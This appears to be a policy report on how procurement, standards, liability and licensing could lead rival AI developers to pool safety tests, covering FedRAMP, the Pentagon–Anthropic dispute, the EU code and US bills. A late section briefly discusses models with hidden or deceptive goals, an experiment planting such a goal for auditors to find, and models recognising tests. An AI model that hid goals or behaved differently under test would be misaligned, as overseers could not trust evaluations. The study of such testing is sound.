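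Developers choose which tests to report on their cards, so an agency may struggle to compare two vendors. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memorandum also expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it, which is soon for a rule that is supposed to justify years of joint research.

Individual departments have since written their own versions. The Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory across its contracts in May. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers template language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. The budget office's memorandum exempts national security systems, so it does not bind the Pentagon's most sensitive purchases.

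The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, has come closer to a safety requirement with a new clause for AI contracts that took effect on 19 October. The clause lets the government run automated assessments of a vendor's model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors and suspend use of the model at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The vendor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails.

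Like the main vendor, subcontractors that develop, deploy or monitor a model handling government data must accept the clause, which overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The clause does not name a safety test or set a pass mark. Developers cannot prepare for the assessment by working on a test together, because they do not know whether GSA would use it. GSA could change this by announcing which tests it will accept. It has already reserved the right to assess safety, and it plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, in which the US institute or the developers could propose a test.

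### FedRAMP, one review for many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the closest thing in federal purchasing to the FDA's qualification procedure. Agencies can rely on its security reviews of cloud services instead of each starting from scratch.

FedRAMP was slow for most of its history. By mid-2024 it had authorised fewer than 350 services in ten years and had a backlog of at least 75 (FedRAMP, 2025). Providers often spent years preparing documents, finding an agency to sponsor them and waiting for the review (FedTech, *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services*, 2026). Secureframe, which sells compliance software, says the old process was too expensive for most cloud providers to attempt. FedRAMP has proposed asking providers and their outside assessors what they spend, with a promise not to name them unless the law requires it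 (*FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*).

In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster route called 20x, which automates much of the checking and does not require a sponsor. GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP had completed 114 authorisations by July of that fiscal year, more than double the previous year's total. By the end of September it had completed 144 and cleared the backlog. Only about a dozen of the 144 used the new route, so most of the improvement came from handling ordinary applications faster. GovWhitePapers, a publisher of papers on government technology, reports that the average time fell from more than 12 months to five weeks, even though FedRAMP lost 50 staff and about half its budget. The five-week average probably excludes the time companies spend preparing.

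FedRAMP opened the new route more widely in August 2026 and is keeping the old one for now, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). A review that takes weeks would suit AI developers much better than the FDA's biomarker programme, which takes years.

However, FedRAMP shares a different thing from the FDA.

| | FDA qualification | FedRAMP authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| What officials review | A test, such as a urine marker | One company's service |
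| Who can rely on the decision | Any drug developer, for the stated use | Any federal agency that wants the service |
| Does a competitor benefit? | Yes, it can use the test too | No, it needs its own authorisation |

FedRAMP saves buyers from repeating work but gives sellers little reason to pool their evidence. A provider that pays for a review keeps the benefit, which avoids the free-rider problem. But a programme that simply copied FedRAMP for AI models would produce a separate file on each developer, much as the voluntary testing agreements do.

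Companies have worked together on the rules themselves. FedRAMP spent about a year drafting its 2026 rules with suggestions from companies and other interested parties. The companies had a reason to help because they would have to pass reviews under those rules. An AI safety institute could use the same approach to get developers to agree on a common test, even if each developer later took it alone.

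Government authorisation may not protect a company if officials later change their minds. In June 2025 GSA and the Pentagon cleared Anthropic's Claude models at FedRAMP's "High" level, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Eight months later the Pentagon declared the company a security risk.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

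In 2026 the Pentagon used its purchasing power to try to make Anthropic remove safety limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using the company's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning attacks by weapons that operate without human control. The Pentagon had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years with those limits in place.

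In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company kept the first because Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

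Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the company's case in California, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with it.

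Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results:

- In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, but Anthropic cannot access or alter Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries was still emailing Amodei about a contract, writing "we are very close here". Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes.
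- In Washington, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 on 25 September to let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain under a 2018 procurement security law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

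The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about control. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses of it. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

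A buyer can refuse a supplier's terms without trying to cut the supplier off from its other customers. Such an attempt could discourage cooperation on safety more than the refusal itself. Joint safety work depends on developers being frank about what their models cannot do reliably. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could chill professional debate about AI risks.

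The dispute also shows how a buyer with several suppliers can set them against one another. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. When the buyer wants fewer limits, competition for its contracts rewards the developer with the fewest. The same competition could favour safety if the buyer asked for evidence that a model behaves as intended.

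Civilian agencies nearly adopted similar terms. An early 2026 draft of GSA's clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". GSA had pulled back from this by June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### How much is a federal contract worth to a developer?

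The Pentagon agreement was small compared with Anthropic's business. The company's securities filing of November 2026 put its revenue for the third quarter at $17 billion. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter:

$25 million ÷ $17,000 million ≈ 0.15 percent

At that rate, Anthropic earned the full value of the two-year agreement in a little over a day. A year earlier, the same $25 million would have been about 1.8 percent of its quarterly revenue of $1.4 billion. A fixed-size contract therefore loses most of its influence as a developer grows, unless the government buys more.

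The value of acceptance in the joining condition, V, is smaller still, because a company keeps only part of its revenue as profit. Suppose, with an invented figure, that Anthropic kept 10 percent of the $200 million, so that V is $20 million. If joining a consortium raised the chance of official acceptance by 40 percentage points, as in the earlier examples, the expected gain would be $8 million, which is less than the $10 million cost of joining.

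This calculation leaves out several benefits. Classified work may be worth more than its price because few companies can do it. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for its Top Secret clearance, and a new competitor would have to do the same. A government contract may also impress private customers, although it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of the product's quality.

Private buyers who follow the government's lead could matter much more. After the Pentagon acted, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work on an FDA contract. After the Washington ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

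Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company had a reason to estimate high, but even $2 billion is ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. At the same invented profit rate and the same 40 points, avoiding that loss would be worth $80 million, enough for the company to join.

However, the larger figure comes from a punishment, and an ordinary purchasing rule would not have the same effect. Lin ruled that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A rule that lawfully made a shared safety test a condition of sale would threaten the government's own purchases and some of the work contractors do for it. That business would probably be worth closer to $20 million than $200 million to a developer.

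Agencies could increase that value by acting together. If the Pentagon, GSA and the civilian departments all accepted one test, as agencies accept one FedRAMP review, a developer would have all its federal sales at stake instead of a single contract. Agencies would also have to reward joint evidence specifically, because under the current rules each developer can satisfy an agency with its own system card, much as a drug company can often get a biomarker accepted on its own.

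## Can technical standards do the work of FDA-accepted evidence?

Technical standards can partly substitute for FDA-accepted evidence, but only where following them earns a company a legal or commercial benefit. As of December 2026, no authority offers such a benefit for passing a particular test of frontier models. The European Union comes closest, with a code of practice that makes it easier for AI developers to show they obey the law.

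A technical standard is a written agreement on how to do something, such as test a motorcycle helmet. It can work much like FDA qualification. Competitors agree on a method, an authority checks and recognises it, and any company that follows it benefits, including companies that did not help write it.

A standard has little influence if following it brings no benefit. The House Science Committee (2026) describes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance for organisations that manage AI risks, and the framework imposes no penalty on a developer that ignores it.

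A developer has more reason to join a standards drafting group when fines are more likely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer sees a 5 percent chance of a $1 billion fine under a safety law, and following a recognised standard would cut that chance to 1 percent. Recognition is worth 0.04 × $1 billion = $40 million to the developer. If joining the group raises the chance of recognition by 40 percentage points, the developer expects to gain $16 million, which is more than the $10 million cost of joining. But if the regulator hardly ever fines anyone and the chance of a fine is only 0.5 percent, even a standard that removed the whole risk would be worth just $5 million. The expected gain from joining would then be at most $2 million, so the developer would stay out.

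### The EU's presumption of conformity

Since 1985 many EU product laws have set only the "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies, as the European Ombudsman explains. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has asked those bodies to write in support of a particular law. The process has four steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, listing the legal requirements that the standard should cover.
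2. Experts from industry, research and civil society draft the standard. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the company broke the law. The review in step 3 resembles the FDA's review of the kidney tests, and the benefit is similar, since a company that relies on an accepted method no longer has to defend the method.

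*Article 40* of the EU AI Act offers a presumption of conformity to general-purpose models as well as to high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or policing. So far, the Commission has requested standards only for high-risk systems. It is delaying standards for general-purpose models to see first how the code of practice works, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. A frontier developer therefore has no harmonised standard to follow for its model.

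Even the standards for high-risk systems, due in August 2025, are late. That October the standards bodies adopted exceptional measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), and asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, wrote of heated debates among the hundreds of experts involved about working methods and who could take part.

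The standards bodies adopted the first finished standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers a company's quality management system, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout an AI system's life. A company could follow it without learning whether a frontier model can help someone attack a power grid.

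The delay affected the law itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, names the late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Companies that want the rules to come later therefore have little reason to hurry the drafting, which is a weakness of relying on standards.

### What signing the EU code of practice earns

For general-purpose models, the code of practice stands in for the missing standards. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions, and the Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

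The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

Signing brings a company several advantages:

- It can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act.
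- The Commission concentrates on whether the company is following the code, which makes enforcement more predictable.
- Until August 2026, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.
- Signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

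The code has become a standard even for companies that rejected it. A company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. The European Commission warns that such companies may get more requests for information and for access to their models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers before the EU, says the AI Office's first requests showed that it expected companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way.

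A code of practice has weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers may rely on a code to show compliance only until a harmonised standard is published, and only the standard gives them a presumption of conformity.

The code has also given the AI Office a convening role, as chair of the Signatory Taskforce that the signatories set up to apply the code consistently. Among the AI safety institutes, this is probably the nearest equivalent to the FDA's position in 2006. Rival developers meet under a body that can recommend penalties against them or spare them, and what they agree on there may affect how the Commission interprets the code.

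But a developer gets the code's advantages by signing and following it, and gains nothing extra by contributing a safety test to the group. It can also sign at any time, so it loses little by letting others work out the details first. Merck and Novartis had less reason to wait, because the kidney application depended on their data.

### What American state laws recognise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mentions standards but does not reward companies for using them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A developer could apparently comply by explaining that it has adopted none. The California Governor's Office (2025) summarised the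 requirement as describing how the company "has incorporated" these standards and practices, a stronger duty than the law imposes.

The law does give a standard some force once a company has adopted it. Developers must comply with their own published frameworks and must not make materially false statements about doing so, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer commits in its framework to running a shared test, skipping the test could break the law. That makes the promise more credible to rivals, but it may also lead cautious companies to make vaguer ones.

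New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and now closely resembles California's law. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes two requirements that lawmakers removed from the amended version the governor signed in March 2026: a yearly independent audit and a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These requirements would have made a good safety test much more valuable.

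Both states recognise federal rules only for reporting serious safety incidents. A developer may report under a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's procedure if the state has found the federal version equivalent or stricter. Since guidance documents can count, the US institute might be able to write reporting rules that have legal effect in both states without new power from Congress. But the provision applies only after an incident, and neither state accepts a federal test as proof that a model is safe to release.

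New York's new office within its Department of Financial Services has broad power to write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, so it could ask for results from a named test. California's law gives the agency that administers it no similar power. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, criticises the California law as hard to update and argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. The White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, which could remove both the framework requirement and the recognition of federal guidance.

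Texas goes further in recognising a NIST document. Its AI law, also in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. However, the law mainly prohibits intentional misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, so the defence is of little use to a developer worried that a frontier model might behave unexpectedly.

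### Lawsuits and insurance

A standard can also matter after something has gone wrong, because American negligence cases usually depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care. Following an accepted standard is evidence of reasonable care, and ignoring one can be evidence against it.

Following industry custom does not settle whether a company was negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the owner, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. By the same reasoning, AI developers that agreed on an easy test could not count on passing it to protect them from liability.

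Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit over a $5 billion disaster, and that following an accepted test would lower its chance of losing from 50 to 30 percent. An accepted test is then worth 0.02 × 0.2 × $5 billion = $20 million to the developer. If joining again raises the chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points, the expected gain from joining is 0.4 × $20 million = $8 million. That is less than the $10 million cost, but it could persuade a company that also expects to benefit in Europe to join.

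Liability can also discourage cooperation. A company that helps publish a demanding test, fails it and releases the model anyway gives plaintiffs useful evidence, so its lawyers might prefer that the industry had no agreed test.

Legislators can reduce this worry by making the protection explicit. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. The law gave NIST no power over Ohio businesses, but it gave them a legal reason to follow NIST's voluntary framework. A state could do the same for a safety test that the US institute had checked.

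Insurers can give companies a reason to meet a standard without legislation, by charging less to those that meet it or refusing to cover those that do not. American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, when electric wiring was new and causing fires. The nuclear industry's insurer reads reports from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying something similar for AI agents. It has written a standard, AIUC-1, and offers insurance to companies whose agents pass an audit against it.

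This suits businesses that sell or use agents better than it suits the largest developers, which can absorb many losses themselves. Insurers also need a history of claims to set a price, and none exists for the disasters that frontier safety tests are meant to prevent.

### The US institute's standards work

The US institute has mostly published voluntary guidance and asked for comments on it. In January 2025, before it was renamed, it released a second draft of guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models. A year later it published draft advice on running and reporting automated benchmark tests, in which software grades a model's answers to a fixed set of questions.

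Much of its newer work concerns AI agents. In January 2026 it asked the public how to secure them, for example against instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. In February it started the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents to other software, and research on agents' security and identity.

Companies take part mainly by commenting on drafts and sending engineers to private standards bodies. In February 2024 the Commerce Department also announced a consortium of more than 200 members to support the institute, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as universities and nonprofits. Even without gatekeeping power, the institute could evidently gather rival developers, but it could not offer them a decision based on the tests they worked on.

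AI agents may be the best subject for cooperation without a regulatory decision. A company that sells agents wants them to work with other companies' software, and its customers want to know that an attacker cannot hijack them. Standards would therefore help it sell agents, much as better machines helped the chip makers in Sematech. A shared test for whether a model deceives its own developer has less commercial appeal, so cooperation on it depends more on someone in authority accepting the result.

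### Is the science ready for a standard?

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that AI is hard to standardise because a model can answer the same question differently each time, its behaviour depends on the data behind it, and the methods for evaluating it are immature.

| | KIM-1, as the FDA accepted it | A test for deception in AI models |
|---|---|---|
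| Claim | The marker reveals sudden drug-induced kidney damage in rats | Differs from test to test |
| Independent check | A pathologist grades the kidney tissue from 0 to 5 | No agreed equivalent |
| Performance | 0.89 out of 1 for tubule damage in Novartis's rats | No common score |
| Can the subject recognise the test? | No | Sometimes |

The FDA could judge KIM-1, a urine marker of kidney injury, because scientists had another way to find out which rats were injured. Researchers who test AI models for deception usually cannot look inside a model to confirm the result.

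They can, however, deliberately train a model to have a hidden goal and then see whether a test finds it, much as the kidney researchers used known toxins. Anthropic did this in 2025 with four teams of researchers. Three found the goal, while the fourth, which could use the model only as an outside customer would, did not. A standard could include a similarly narrow claim, such as how often a method finds a certain type of planted goal when testers have full access. That would not prove that the method finds goals that arose by accident, just as the FDA did not accept the rat results as a basis for routinely monitoring people.

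The EU code makes much broader demands. One of its commitments requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk and to promote "a healthy risk culture". This commitment needed clarification, so the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses its wording and purpose and offers developers a checklist. Good management may prevent more accidents than any one test, but two competent assessors can disagree about whether a company has a healthy risk culture. Each company can also write its own risk management policies, so companies have less reason to pool evidence about them.

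### Would companies write themselves an easy standard?

AI companies have an incentive to favour tests that their own models already pass. They also know more about their models than any official does, so they could make a weak test look demanding. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups and researchers complain that the strictest duties in the EU's rules depend on developers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

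The FDA's reviewers dealt with the same problem by challenging the companies' analysis of the kidney data. A standards body can ask independent experts to write the text, as the EU did for its code, and the Commission can refuse to recognise a harmonised standard that falls short of the law. These checks work only if the reviewers understand the tests, and the AI safety institutes are well suited to that job. The US institute could review a test written by developers, even if a state or an insurer attached the benefit to it.

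Separating the two roles also lowers the antitrust risk, which is greater when competitors agree to follow a standard than when they only write one. If the reward comes from an insurer or a government, each company can decide for itself whether to follow the standard.

### Can a standard keep up with the models?

The EU's first AI standard took effect 14 months after the original deadline for the full set of standards, and AI companies released several generations of models in that time. The FDA was also slow, but rat kidneys have not changed since 2008. A set of questions that separated dangerous models from harmless ones in 2025 may be far too easy for every model on sale in 2026. Developers can also train models on questions that have become public.

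The European Commission says the AI Office will review the EU code at least every two years and can update it sooner. Frequent updates would help, but even yearly revisions would lag behind the companies' releases. Standardising the parts of a test that change slowly would be more practical. A standard could specify how testers remove a model's safeguards, how long they try, how many times they repeat each task and how they report failures, while a body such as the US institute replaces the tasks and keeps the new ones secret.

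Developers would then know how officials will test a model without being able to train for the exact tasks, but they would have to trust the institute to keep the difficulty comparable from year to year. They would also have to give the institute some of their best test ideas, which they have more reason to do if a good result counts in a decision they care about.

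## Would licensing AI models supply the missing leverage?

Licensing would give the government the power over AI releases that the US institute lacks, but it probably would not be enough to make rival developers pool their safety tests. Developers would also need a way to get officials to accept tests they had built together, and the main federal proposals of late 2026 do little to provide one.

Under a true licensing law, a developer must get permission before it releases a model. Several proposals described as licensing would instead let the developer release the model unless the government blocks it. The difference matters most when nobody has good evidence about whether a model is safe, because a licensing law would then keep the model off the market, while a power to block would leave it available.

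### What the bills would do

An early proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, came close to the FDA's system. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would have kept advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria under a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The test results were also meant to help the government write later rules.

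By December 2026 Congress had three more detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It is the only one of the three that requires approval before every release of an advanced model. Private verification organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* for putting "truly independent monitors" inside all the companies, including those that would not volunteer.

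The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The US institute would have binding powers to make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to require a minimum of human oversight, which could in effect rule out fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties.

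Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it, although the emergency power to stop a model would apply almost at once. A company that releases a model every two months would release nine before the main requirements started.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors in July 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A 269-page draft of a broader AI law had been released seven weeks earlier. Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the act in November. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

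The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license the testers instead of the models. It works as follows:

1. An organisation that wants to assess developers sends the Commerce Department a plan. The plan sets out its benchmarks and methods, and how it will keep them up to date.
2. The department licenses the organisation only if it is independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan is adequate.
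3. The organisation assesses the largest developers' safety frameworks, management and handling of risks.
4. It loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be too risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to make the changes it recommended.

The department could also revoke a licence if new technology made the organisation's methods obsolete. Developers that broke the law could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

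Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

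The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government would have to prove the risk in court. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would make that wording more precise.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Private verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
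| Who decides? | A Commerce Department regulator, before each release | The commerce secretary, who can block a model | The commerce secretary, through emergency orders | A court, at the government's request |
| What evidence counts? | The organisations' test results | Results measured against government standards | Assessments by methods that the department approved (July text) | Evidence of an imminent disaster |
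| How can a developer object? | In court, after the decision | In court, after the decision; sponsors promise "due process" | In court, after the decision | In court, before the government can block the model |
| Would rivals gain by pooling evidence? | Little, since each model needs its own approval | Perhaps, if the government adopted a shared test as its standard | Perhaps, if several testing organisations used the same test | Very little |

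The entries on court challenges assume that the ordinary rules would apply, under which people can challenge most final decisions by federal agencies in court unless Congress has removed that right. The promise of due process for the SAFE AI Act comes from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Anthropic's draft differs most from FDA approval, because the government would have to prove a model was dangerous before stopping it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. After the June export-control letter, Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved. But if officials must show imminent danger, they have no use for evidence about slower risks, so developers have little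 reason to collect it together.

### The prospects in Congress

A Senate deal on AI looked possible in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block models, in return for overriding state AI laws. By October, a deal on the bill under discussion, from the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, still seemed far off, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

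Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to models.

The November elections shifted the balance of power in Congress towards the Democrats. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice. The party has not agreed on how to handle AI and data centres. Some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work from their own committees.

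Democrats will also need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing, so a veto is a real possibility. Overriding it would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Bills that do not pass by early January will expire with the current Congress, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

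### The scholarly debate over an FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments and the government bases its decision to license the product at least partly on them. They think a simple copy of this system would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons:

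- It is hard to define the product. A pill stays the same after approval, while a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools.
- Nobody knows what some of the harms would look like, let alone how likely they are.
- The risks can spread. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, but a model can harm people who have never used it.
- Many parties share the work. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

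Carpenter and Ezell do not reject approval outright. They expect better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation to solve some of these problems.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is more favourable in *Safe Before Sale* (2023). Its main lesson from the FDA is that developers should have to prove their products safe, with the regulator involved from development until well after release. The AI Now Institute puts more weight on information. It argues that FDA rules make companies produce reliable evidence they might not otherwise collect, including evidence that their products work. Such evidence would be useful for AI even if nobody feared a catastrophe, because customers often have to rely on the seller's claims about what a model can do.

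### What would count as passing?

A drug trial has an endpoint, an outcome researchers choose in advance, such as how many patients survive for a year. AI has no agreed equivalent for most of the dangers the bills cover.

The July FRONTIER text borrows the FDA's basic test, because a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The benefits are larger as long as the chance of disaster is below

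$50 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 5 percent

An evaluator who can say only that the chance of disaster is between 0.1 and 10 percent cannot decide whether a model passes. Even with a precise estimate, a model with a 4 percent chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster would pass. The FDA can accept serious risks in a cancer drug because the patient who takes the risk may also benefit. With AI, most of the benefit may go to a company and its customers while strangers bear the risk.

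In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that drugs worked, but the FDA did not define an adequate and well-controlled trial in its regulations until 1970. The legal requirement gave companies a reason to improve their trials, and a licensing law might do the same for AI testing. But AI regulators would have less to build on than the FDA did, because scientists had been running randomised drug trials since the 1940s and the method already worked.

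Regulators could start with narrower questions. Testers can show fairly convincingly that a model is too weak to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack if they remove its safeguards and try hard to make it succeed. It is much harder to show that a capable model's safeguards will hold up against every user. A sensible regulator might therefore approve weak models quickly and ask for more evidence as models become more capable.

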